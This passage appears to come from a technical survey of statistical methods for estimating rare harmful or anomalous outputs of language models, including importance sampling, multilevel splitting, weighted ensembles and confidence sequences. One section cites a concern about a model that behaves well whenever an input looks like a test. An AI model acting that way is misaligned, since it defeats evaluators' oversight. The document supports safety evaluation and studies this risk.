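(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and falls as they become more unequal. For the search with 100 queries to A and 900 to B, it is about 100, which is a useful warning. But if all 1,000 queries go to B, the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000, even though the search has missed most of the risk.

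We can detect that mistake from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but here is 0.001. However, a search that skipped B would have an average weight of 0.999 and an effective sample size of 1,000, and would still miss more than a third of the failures. The effective sample size can also be too pessimistic, because it doesn't depend on which draws were harmful. In the severity example it is only about 250.

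To prevent very large weights, the evaluator can draw a share α of the samples from the reference distribution. The proposal becomes αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. This also guarantees the support condition, and for rare failures it limits the estimate's variance to about 1/α times that of a random sample of the same size.

An estimate can be poor even when the weights are bounded. In the two-family search, no weight was above 10. Even if half of the 1,000 queries came from the reference distribution and the rest went to B, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no failures in A. Mixing limits the damage from a bad proposal, but it doesn't make the search better at finding failures that the proposal undersamples.

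### Underestimates that look precise

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a proposal distribution can miss a whole region of failures while the error estimated from the sample looks small. In their example, a system fails when a normally distributed input is very high or very low, and the tester samples around the high end.

For instance, suppose the input is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails above 4 or below −3. The true failure rate is 0.00138, nearly all of it from the low end. A tester who draws 10,000 inputs from the same distribution shifted to centre on 4 would get an estimate of about 0.000032, which is 44 times too low, with an apparent margin of error of about 4%. The support condition holds because this proposal can produce any input, but the chance that a given draw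 is below −3 is about one in a trillion.

Their solution is to locate every separate region of failures and sample around the most likely point in each. They find the regions with a classifier designed never to label a failure as safe, so its mistakes make the estimate too high instead of too low. They tested the approach on a driving algorithm. The guarantee requires the failures to form regions with a particular geometric structure, and there is little reason to expect that structure among the prompts that make a language model fail.

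### Estimating the risk of a single query

Importance sampling also works for a model's random responses to one fixed query. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate a query's elicitation probability. Their proposal distribution is an altered version of the target model that produces harmful outputs more often.

Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the evaluator can calculate it under both the target and the proposal. The estimate is the average, over outputs x drawn from the proposal, of

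[p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the output harmful. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and each is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the target, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.0003.

The proposal must produce the same kinds of harmful output as the target. A proposal that differs more from the target may produce harmful outputs more often, but the target might almost never produce those outputs. Angell and colleagues therefore adjust how far the proposal departs from the target, how much of the target's probabilities to mix in at each token, and how many tokens to generate before switching to the target. After the switch, each token has the same probability under both distributions, so only the earlier tokens affect the weight.

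Mixing at every token satisfies the support condition but limits the weights less than mixing whole outputs does. If half of each token's probability comes from the target, each token can at most double the weight. The upper bound is therefore 2¹⁰⁰ for an output of 100 tokens, but only 32 if sampling switches to the target alone after five tokens.

To choose the settings, they generate outputs from proposals with random settings and reweight the harmful ones to represent the target's own harmful outputs. They then pick the settings that make those outputs most likely, which is called the cross-entropy method. They did this with 10% of the StrongREJECT queries and used the same proposal for all of them. For every target model, this proposal gave a lower mean squared error than the alternatives they tried.

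Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 outputs per query generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 outputs of the target model. Angell and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The saving in computing time is probably smaller, because the evaluator first has to choose a proposal distribution and then compute probabilities under both the proposal and the target model.

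The 10,000 outputs also gave the shares of queries with at least one harmful output:

| Model | One answer, always the likeliest next token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per query.

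When Angell and colleagues compared the two methods, they left out queries with no harmful outputs among the 10,000, which excluded 82% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison is therefore good evidence for probabilities of about one in 10,000 or more, but it can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query to Phi-4. If the proposal missed a way that Phi-4 answers that query harmfully, the estimate could be far too low.

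They also checked the estimates with new samples. For each of 100 queries, they took the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk and sampled 100 ordinary outputs from the target model. With Llama-3.1-8B, 61% of queries produced at least one harmful output, compared with 11% for the original wordings. Chance alone would not explain such a large increase, so the estimates were good at identifying risky paraphrases.

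Importance sampling also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and made-up facts. On 20 queries for each, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. All these experiments used single questions and models that don't reason at length before answering. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

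### Rare outputs over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the opposite case, in which the input is random and the model always gives its most likely output. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a small language model choose a particular next token. They tested three models, with one, two and four layers, on eight types of input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. They drew each input token independently, so the probability of any input was easy to calculate.

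Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the target tokens' probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each method to 65,536 model runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the target tokens even once.

One of their two importance sampling methods is an adaptive search. After each batch of inputs, it measures which tokens push the model towards the target output and makes those tokens more likely in the next batch. The estimate is still unbiased because the method weights each batch using the known probabilities it was sampled from. The two-line proof applies to each batch separately, given the earlier results. Choosing inputs based on earlier results therefore doesn't prevent unbiased estimation, as long as the evaluator knows the probability of each choice and fixes the number of batches in advance.

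The other method, adapted from the GCG attack, changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs closer to producing the target. It handles interactions between tokens better and was more accurate on the larger models, but the batch method was more accurate on the smaller ones. Both methods outperformed ordinary sampling and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity.

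These comparisons used a scoring rule that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. An evaluator of a real system would not have the true probabilities needed to fit this formula, and the raw estimates could be less accurate than the adjusted ones.

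### Why most red-team logs cannot be reweighted

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the evaluator can calculate the weights. This is impossible for most red-team logs. When a person reads ten answers and then invents a prompt, nobody knows how likely they were to write that prompt. The evaluator would also need to know how likely an ordinary user was to send the same text.

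If a language model wrote the attacks, the evaluator can calculate the probability of each one, provided the team saved the attacking model, its settings and everything in its context. But the weights may vary too much to be useful. If each token in a 200-token prompt is 10% more likely under the attacking model than among users, the whole prompt is about 190 million times as likely under that model. Small differences in style between prompts could change the weights by a factor of thousands, and a handful of prompts would dominate the estimate.

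Automated attacks that always continue from the highest-scoring prompt can violate the support condition, because at each step the probability of continuing from any other prompt is zero.

The evaluator could weight whole families of requests instead of exact prompts, but this assumes that the search's prompts within each family resemble users' prompts. If a red team improved its family B prompts until they succeeded 60% of the time instead of 30%, B's contribution to the estimate would double. The same problem affects CART, because its Challenger rewrites prompts within each risk category.

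A team that wants to reweight its results has to plan the reweighting before the search. It could choose families by a random rule that gives each one a minimum probability, draw from a pool of prompts whose frequencies among users are known, and record the probability of every choice.

### Adding up harmful branches

An evaluator who has access to the model's output probabilities doesn't need the search's probabilities. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* treats all possible outputs to one prompt as a tree that branches at each token. The search uses the model's internal activity to find branches that look likely to become harmful. When the judge labels a partial output harmful, the method adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch.

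The branches don't overlap, so their total probability can't be higher than the probability of harmful output. This lower bound holds with certainty whatever rule guided the search, though a poor rule makes it lower.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B about the best ways to rob a bank. With about 1,000 generated tokens, the highest lower bound on the probability of a harmful output was 0.00000134. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful outputs, and the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to about 10%. Together, these results put the probability between about one in 750,000 and one in ten. Other prompts had much smaller lower bounds, some below 10⁻³⁰.

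The certainty applies only to what the judge labels harmful. In three of the four experiments, the judge only looked for certain keywords, so it would label even a warning as harmful if the warning contained one. The method also assumes that once a partial output is harmful, nothing the model writes afterwards can make it harmless.

This type of search can show that a model is capable of a harmful output, but not that it is safe. To get an upper limit on the probability of a harmful output in the same way, the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of complete harmless outputs, since a partial output that looks harmless might still become harmful. When answers are long, there are far too many possible outputs for the evaluator to cover most of the probability.

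### Estimates that don't require a failure

Importance sampling and the tree search both give an estimate of zero if they find no failures. Wu and Hilton describe a case where finding a failure is practically impossible but estimating its probability is easy. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the code as random gives a probability of one in 2²⁵⁶.

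The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that safety evaluators need estimates of this kind. A red team's way of writing prompts might have a small chance of causing a catastrophe even if it has never caused one. A particular concern in the essay is a model that behaves well whenever an input looks like a test. Such a model might make a mistake too rarely for a red team to see, but still far more often than a harmless model would cause a catastrophe by accident. A rough estimate could then be enough to distinguish the two models.

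*Competing with sampling*, a later essay from the Center, gives an example of how this might work. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary sampling would need about 10¹⁸ outputs to find one, but about three million are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities separately.

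The estimate depends on whether the conditions are independent. If the same rare input triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. The Center hopes to establish whether they are independent from the structure of the network, but its 2024 essay shows how a method that works through the network layer by layer can go wrong. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but a method that treats them as unrelated would estimate a 50% chance of a match.

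Estimates from a network's structure also depend on the reference distribution. The 2024 essay acknowledges that if a model misbehaves only on one particular input and the red team's process could never produce that input, the estimate will miss the danger.

One of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods was an early test of the idea. It splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs every first part in the sample with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

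The Center has since had better results with simpler networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes methods that estimate a network's average output without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best of these methods were more accurate than ordinary sampling across a wide range of computation levels, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. For rare outputs, the error was sometimes below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than ordinary sampling could detect with a similar amount of computation. These networks were untrained, with random weights. The Center expects trained networks to be much harder, because training can create patterns that the current method doesn't track.

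## Estimating a rare probability in stages

Evaluators can't reweight most red-team logs, because nobody recorded how likely each step of the search was. Multilevel splitting is an adaptive search that tracks these probabilities as it runs. Like an automated attacker, it keeps the most severe results and searches for similar ones. But it changes inputs by a rule that preserves the reference distribution, and it records what share of the probability remains after each round.

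A rare probability can be estimated as a product of larger ones. Suppose one output in ten scores above 0.2, one in ten of those scores above 0.4, one in ten of those above 0.7, and one in ten of those above 0.9. The probability of scoring above 0.9 is then 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Each factor is easy to estimate if the evaluator can sample from outputs that passed the previous threshold.

### The algorithm

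Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a form of splitting called subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in engineering in 2001. With their settings, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the reference distribution, run the model on each and score the outputs.
2. Keep the 100 inputs with the most severe outputs. The lowest of their scores is the first threshold.
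3. Start a Markov chain, a kind of random walk, from each of the 100. At each step, propose a small random change to the input, using a rule that leaves the reference distribution unchanged.
4. Run the model on the changed input. If the score meets the threshold, move there. If not, stay at the old input and count it again.
5. Take nine steps from each start. The 900 results and the 100 starting inputs form a new set of 1,000.
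6. Repeat from step 2 until at least 100 of the 1,000 reach the target severity.
7. Multiply 0.1 for each completed round by the share of the last set that reaches the target.

The rule in step 3 is the main difference between this method and an attack. If the inputs are numbers from a standard normal distribution, the rule accepts a change from z to z′ with probability min(1, exp(−(z′² − z²)/2)). It always accepts a change to a more common value but only sometimes accepts a change to a rarer one. The 100 starting inputs are a roughly fair sample of the region above the threshold, and the rule keeps the sample fair as the chains move. An attacker who accepted any change that raised the score would soon test inputs that the reference distribution almost never produces.

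Splitting is a type of sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move a population of samples through a series of distributions and use weights or survival rates to track probability.

### The cost of a one-in-10,000 estimate

Suppose the true probability is 0.0001 and the chains mix perfectly, so that each set of 1,000 is as good as 1,000 independent draws. The first set needs 1,000 evaluations and the next three need 900 each, for a total of 3,700. The relative variance of each factor is

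(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009.

The four factors together have a relative variance of about 0.036, so the relative error is √0.036, or about 0.19. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 outputs to match this error, roughly 75 times as many as the staged estimate.

The advantage of splitting over direct sampling grows as events get rarer, because each tenfold drop in probability adds only one more round. For a probability of one in 100 million, splitting would need 7,300 evaluations to reach a relative error of 0.27, while direct sampling would need about 1.4 billion.

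### Quantiles, CVaR and expectiles from the same run

The thresholds are also useful as estimates of the 0.9-, 0.99- and 0.999-quantiles, since one output in ten exceeds the first, one in 100 exceeds the second and one in 1,000 exceeds the third.

The evaluator can get the other tail measures by keeping the samples that each round drops. Eshra and colleagues don't report CVaR or expectiles, so what follows is a derivation from the algorithm and not a method they tested. The 900 samples dropped in the first round stand for 90% of the reference distribution, so each has a weight of 0.001. The next 900 stand for 9%, and so on. A run might look like this:

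| Samples | Severity | Weight of each | Total weight | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 dropped in round 1 | Below 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 900 dropped in round 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 900 dropped in round 3 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 in the last set | 0.7 and above | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.80 |

The last two rows make up the worst 1%, so CVaR at 0.99 is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53. This average uses 1,900 samples, whereas only about 37 of 3,700 direct samples would fall in the worst 1%.

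The 0.99 expectile is the severity at which the average shortfall is 99 times the average excess. With these weights, that ratio is about 14 at a severity of 0.2 and 251 at 0.4, so the expectile lies between those severities. The individual scores would give its exact value.

### A precedent in vehicle testing

Engineers used splitting to test automated driving before anyone applied it to language models. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in simulated highway traffic. Their reference distribution covered the weather, the starting positions and speeds of six vehicles, and the behaviour of the other drivers. The score was the shortest time to collision during a simulation of up to ten seconds. This score falls steadily as danger grows, so near misses can guide the search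 towards crashes.

They counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure and estimated about one failure per 10,000 simulations, or one per 1,250 miles. To check the method, they compared seven splitting runs with direct sampling, using the results of about 160,000 direct simulations as the ground truth. For events rarer than about one in 1,000, splitting had a lower variance than direct sampling with the same number of simulations, by up to a factor of ten. This is well below the factor of 75 in the ideal calculation, although the settings were different. Direct sampling was better for more common events.

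The estimate applies to the simulated highway, which had no radar, whereas most cars with OpenPilot use radar to help detect other vehicles. Norden and colleagues warn that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic simulator. The samples also helped find faults. Failures clustered around direct sunlight and heavy rain, and in one crash the planning software accelerated into the car ahead even though the vision system had reported uncertainty about that car's position.

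### RARETRAP

Language models are harder to handle because prompts are made of separate words, and a Markov chain needs a way to take small steps between them. Eshra and colleagues' method, RARETRAP, solves this with an invented distribution of prompts. They draw 200 numbers from a normal distribution and use a fixed random formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where a small "surrogate" language model represents its tokens. They replace each point with the nearest token, join the tokens into a text and send it to the model under test. A small change to the 200 numbers usually changes only some of the tokens.

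The method requires only the tested model's responses, so unlike importance sampling from an altered version of the model, it works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

They measured two behaviours. An output was over-long if it reached 20,000 tokens. For repetition, they calculated the share of two-token sequences in the output that were distinct, did the same for three- and four-token sequences, and subtracted the product of the three shares from 1. An output counted as repetitive if this score was at least 0.99. Here are some of the estimated probabilities:

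| Model | Surrogate | Over-long | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Itself | 0.545 | 0.575 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-14B | Itself | 0.0033 | 0.00041 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0039 | 0.0061 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.086 | 0.00088 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.013 | Not tested |
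| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00034 | Not tested |

The estimate for Claude took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one over-long response. The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, which estimate the 0.9-, 0.99- and 0.999-quantiles of Claude's response length. About a third of the last set of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.001 × 0.335 = 0.000335. The estimate for GPT-5.4 took 1,900 evaluations. In nearly all of its responses that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used up the token budget and the user would have seen no text.

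None of these figures estimates how often the behaviour occurs among users. A formula picked the prompts, which are strings of tokens, and nothing makes them resemble what people type. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them before Claude could answer. Eshra and colleagues present the results only as "controlled reference measures". GPT-5.4's probability is about 39 times Claude's, but the two models ran at different effort settings, which may explain part of the difference.

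Eshra and colleagues say that changing the surrogate, and with it the reference distribution, moves the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest change in their results is a factor of about 59, for over-long output from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. For Qwen3-14B, two surrogates that share a vocabulary gave nearly the same probability of over-long output, but their estimates for repetition differed by a factor of 15.

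A developer who wanted a more relevant figure could draw prompts from a language model trained on user requests. To change a prompt, the chain would cut it at a random point and have that model write a new ending. For prompts of fixed length, this leaves the distribution unchanged, so the rest of the algorithm would work as before.

Eshra and colleagues checked four of their settings against direct sampling, with five RARETRAP runs for each. In all four, the average of the runs fell within the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from the direct samples. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

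### Chains that stay put

The ideal error of 0.19 requires chains that move freely through the region above each threshold. If the chains never move, the 100 starting inputs fill the next set with ten copies each, and the top tenth of that set contains only ten different inputs. After another round, only one is left. The search can't find anything worse than the worst of the original 1,000, however long it continues.

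In practice, chains usually move, but not enough to make their outputs independent. If outputs from the same chain have a correlation of 0.3, each later set of 1,000 gives about as much information as 270 independent draws. The relative error in the one-in-10,000 example then rises from 0.19 to about 0.33, and a margin of error calculated as if the chains mixed perfectly would be much too narrow.

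RARETRAP shows signs of this. Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability that Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would reach 20,000 tokens at 0.0093 and the probability that it would reach 100,000 at 0.015, even though an output can't reach the higher limit without passing the lower one. For Qwen3-14B, the estimate rose from 0.0039 to 0.0076 when they raised the limit to 32,768. Chains that mixed perfectly would seldom produce gaps this large. The researchers may have redrawn the random formula between runs, which would explain part of the difference, but otherwise these estimates are less precise than the ideal calculation suggests.

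An evaluator can check for this by repeating the whole search several times and comparing the results.

### Failures in a region the search never enters

Repeating the search doesn't always expose an error, because several runs can miss the same failures and agree closely on a wrong estimate. Suppose half of a system's failures come from a family of prompts that makes up 0.05% of the reference distribution and fails 10% of the time. The first 1,000 inputs will include none of this family in 61% of runs. If small changes can't turn other prompts into members of the family, all of those runs will miss it, and their estimates will be about half the true rate. Some of the remaining runs will miss it too, because they drew only one member and the first round dropped it for its low score.

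Starting with more inputs would help, as would making larger changes at each step, although chains reject larger changes more often. Norden and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for vehicles, where the kinds of failure that splitting finds depend on the number of samples and how well the chains mix.

### Tied scores and noisy judges

Splitting also needs scores that can separate the top tenth of outputs from the rest. In the running example, 98% of outputs score 0, so the top 100 of the first 1,000 would typically include 80 harmless ones, and the first threshold would be 0. Every output meets that threshold, so the next round would sample the whole reference distribution again. The formula would still multiply by 0.1, making the estimate ten times too low.

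On a scale with few levels, the evaluator can use the levels themselves as thresholds and multiply by the share of samples that pass each one. The running example then gives

0.02 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.001,

which is the true probability of severity 1.0. With 1,000 samples in each round and perfect mixing, this takes 2,730 evaluations and has a relative error of about 0.24, compared with 0.60 for the same number of direct samples. Most of the remaining error comes from the first round, where only about 20 outputs pass and nothing distinguishes one harmless output from another.

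Ties affected RARETRAP too, since many responses have the same length and different sets of 200 numbers can produce the same prompt. In one test with 100 numbers instead of 200, the first two length thresholds for Qwen3-14B were both 275 tokens, and Eshra and colleagues did not report a probability for that test. They acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates and that the method doesn't yet correct for this.

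A noisy judge's false alarms can outnumber real cases of a rare harm in staged estimation, just as they can in random sampling, and they also interfere with the search. If the false alarms are random, the chains tend to get stuck, because a prompt close to one that caused a false alarm is no more likely than any other to cause one.

Human checks can correct the estimate in this case. If the chains mix well, the top-scored outputs are a fair sample of everything the judge would flag, so the evaluator can multiply the estimate by the share of them that people confirm. An ordinary attack log isn't a fair sample. RARETRAP didn't need this correction because a program can count tokens and repetitions exactly. For the same reason, its results are little evidence of how splitting would work with a judge of harmfulness.

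### Severity that gives no warning

The hardest case for splitting is a model that shows no sign of getting closer to failure before it fails. If the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular eight-digit code, a prompt with seven correct digits scores 0, the same as a prompt with none. Splitting then does no better than random sampling, because no intermediate scores show which prompts are closer to causing a failure.

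RARETRAP faced a milder version of this. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the second threshold was 1,267 tokens, and 93% of the answers in the next set ran to 20,000 tokens. The search succeeded because prompts that produced fairly long answers were also more likely to produce endless ones. Most harms might not have a similar warning sign.

A better score could measure how close an output is to failure, even when the output looks harmless. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that training such a score requires examples of the failure, which ordinary sampling rarely produces. The evaluator would have to solve much of the original problem first.

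Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, look for the warning inside the model. They estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt by splitting unfinished answers. Every few tokens, they sort these answers into groups and copy or drop some until each group has about the same number. The answers in each group then share its total weight. For example, if an answer with a weight of 0.001 is alone in its group, the method might replace it with 100 copies with a weight of 0.00001 each. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that count as harmful.

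The model continues each copy at random, so the copies diverge without a Markov chain. The estimate is also unbiased under any grouping rule. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, by Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), similarly proves that, for models that generate data by removing noise, bad guidance makes the estimate more variable but doesn't bias it.

That variability can make an unbiased estimate useless. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability that a small story-writing model would continue a particular opening with toxic text, which direct sampling put at 0.0000124. They ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. In the table, an efficiency above 1 means a method needs fewer samples than direct sampling to reach the same precision.

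| Method | Average estimate | Runs that gave zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen at random | 0.0000214 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Groups based on toxicity so far | 0.0000186 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Groups based on internal activity, then toxicity | 0.0000129 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues' method) | 0.0000167 | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 0.0000137 | 12.5% | 0.47 |

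The last two efficiencies come from applying Liu and colleagues' formula to the spread they report for those methods. Toxicity alone was a poor guide because it reflects only what an unfinished answer already contains, and most toxic stories begin harmlessly. The model's internal activity apparently contained some information about how the story would continue.

The direct figure of 0.0000124 comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, so its relative error is about 28%. This is too large to show whether an average estimate of 0.0000129 is more accurate than one of 0.0000137. The twofold improvement in efficiency is more informative than the averages, but it is modest.

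They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests with 1,024 samples per run. The probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%. For two of the three categories in their main comparison, direct sampling would have been about as precise as their method or slightly more precise.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo takes the other approach, learning functions called "twists" that steer each unfinished answer towards the target. Weights then correct for the steering. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduced a way to learn twists when only the finished answer can be scored. In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng published a version with adaptive levels for rare events. The comparison in the table used the 2024 method, so it doesn't show how well the newer one works.

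Samples from learned steering can give poor estimates if the definition of harm changes later. Liu and colleagues ran each method with a target toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the samples to estimate how often the score would reach 3. The twisted method's estimate was 61% too low because its samples had concentrated on the original target. Three of the four versions of their own method were within about 2%, and the fourth, which used toxicity alone, was 14% off.

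### Choosing between estimators

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the problem that Wu and Hilton studied, in which random inputs very occasionally make a small model choose a particular next token. The model gives every possible token a score, so the gap between the target token's score and the highest score shows how close an input is to producing the target. The search follows this gap until it closes.

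Parulekar and Liu run the search on the model's final internal state instead of its input text. The chains can then take small steps, and the search avoids most of the zero estimates that importance sampling gives for the rarest tokens. But the method has to assume a distribution for the internal states, and it may visit states that no text could produce. They trace their worst underestimates mainly to this assumed distribution rather than to poor mixing, so larger samples would not remove that error.

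Their other contribution is a way to score the estimators. Wu and Hilton's penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu's penalty stays finite, so it doesn't require adjusting the estimates first. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

q^(α−2) × ∫ |t − q| (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running between p and q.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. For any α, the true probability receives the lowest penalty, which is what "proper" means in the title. Ignoring ε, setting α to 2 gives Wu and Hilton's penalty. These are the penalties for being wrong by a factor of ten:

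| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The best method depends on the choice of α. With α at 1.5, splitting did better than every other method on the one- and four-layer models and tied for first on the two-layer model. With α at 2, it did worse than Wu and Hilton's method of dividing the internal state into two parts and recombining them, which tends to overestimate rare probabilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer overestimates, but an auditor with limited time to investigate alarms might not.

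The probabilities treated as true in this test are themselves uncertain for the rarest tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a billion, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion random inputs would produce it only about four times, giving a relative error of about 48%.

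## Intervals that remain valid when sampling depends on earlier results

Importance sampling and splitting can give estimates that are right on average even when the search adapts, but an ordinary 95% interval around those estimates is valid only if the tester fixed the sample size in advance.

### The cost of checking after every batch

Suppose a developer wants to claim that fewer than 0.1% of outputs have severity 1.0. The claim is false in the running example, where the true rate is exactly 0.1%. A 95% upper limit falls below 0.1% after about 2,995 outputs with no failures, 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two or 7,750 with three. The developer has a 5% chance of making the false claim if it plans only one of these checks, and an 11% chance if it makes all four and stops at the first pass. A developer with an unlimited budget who keeps adding such checks will eventually pass one.

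Statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s about using early results to decide whether to collect more data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this after checking whether their results were significant. They argue that researchers need methods that allow the practice, since disapproval has hardly reduced it.

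A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. In at least 95% of studies, every interval in a 95% confidence sequence contains the true value, so the tester can stop at any time and for any reason and the interval is still valid. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals guarantee 95% coverage only at each sample size considered separately.

### A confidence sequence from a betting game

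Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least p. Let X be 1 if the next output is a failure and 0 otherwise. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(p − X),

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler can choose λ in the light of earlier results, but it can't be negative or so large that the money could fall below zero.

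If the true rate is p, the factor averages 1, so the gambler's expected money after the next test equals the amount they have now. A quantity that has this property and never falls below zero is called a nonnegative martingale. If the true rate is above p, the gambler loses money on average.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 20 and average more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The tester can therefore rule out p as soon as the money reaches 20. Playing the same game against every possible rate gives a 95% confidence sequence, which consists of the rates not yet ruled out.

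The largest allowed bet multiplies the money by 1/(1 − p) after each harmless output, so the money reaches 20 after exactly the number of clean outputs that the rule of three requires. But a single failure reduces it to zero. A bet half that size survives failures and grows more slowly. The gambler can also put half the money on each. The table shows how many outputs each strategy needs to rule out a rate of 0.1%:

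| Method | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size fixed in advance | 2,995 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| Largest bet | 2,995 | Never | Never |
| Half-size bet | 5,990 | 7,370 | 8,760 |
| Half the money on each | 3,530 | 8,760 | 10,140 |

### Quantiles, CVaR and expectiles at every sample size

A quantile can be treated as a rate, because the share of outputs that score at or below it is known. Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, use this to derive confidence sequences for quantiles of independent scores. After n outputs, a 95% upper bound on the quantile at level p is the sample quantile at level p + u, where

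u = 1.5√(p(1 − p)ℓ) + 0.8ℓ and ℓ = [1.4 log log(2.1n) + log(5/0.05)] / n.

For the 0.99-quantile, this bound stays at the top of the severity scale until the tester has about 2,800 outputs, whereas a tester who fixes the sample size in advance needs only 299 outputs for a useful bound. The difference then narrows, and with 10,000 outputs the upper bound is the 53rd-largest score, compared with the 84th-largest for a fixed sample size. Howard and Ramdas also give a version that is usually tighter in practice but requires solving an equation numerically.

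For all quantiles at once, they put a band around the distribution function. With 95% confidence, the observed function is never further from the true one than

0.85√([log log(en) + 8.3] / n),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. This is 0.087 for 1,000 outputs, about twice the width of the two-sided DKW band for a fixed sample size, 0.043.

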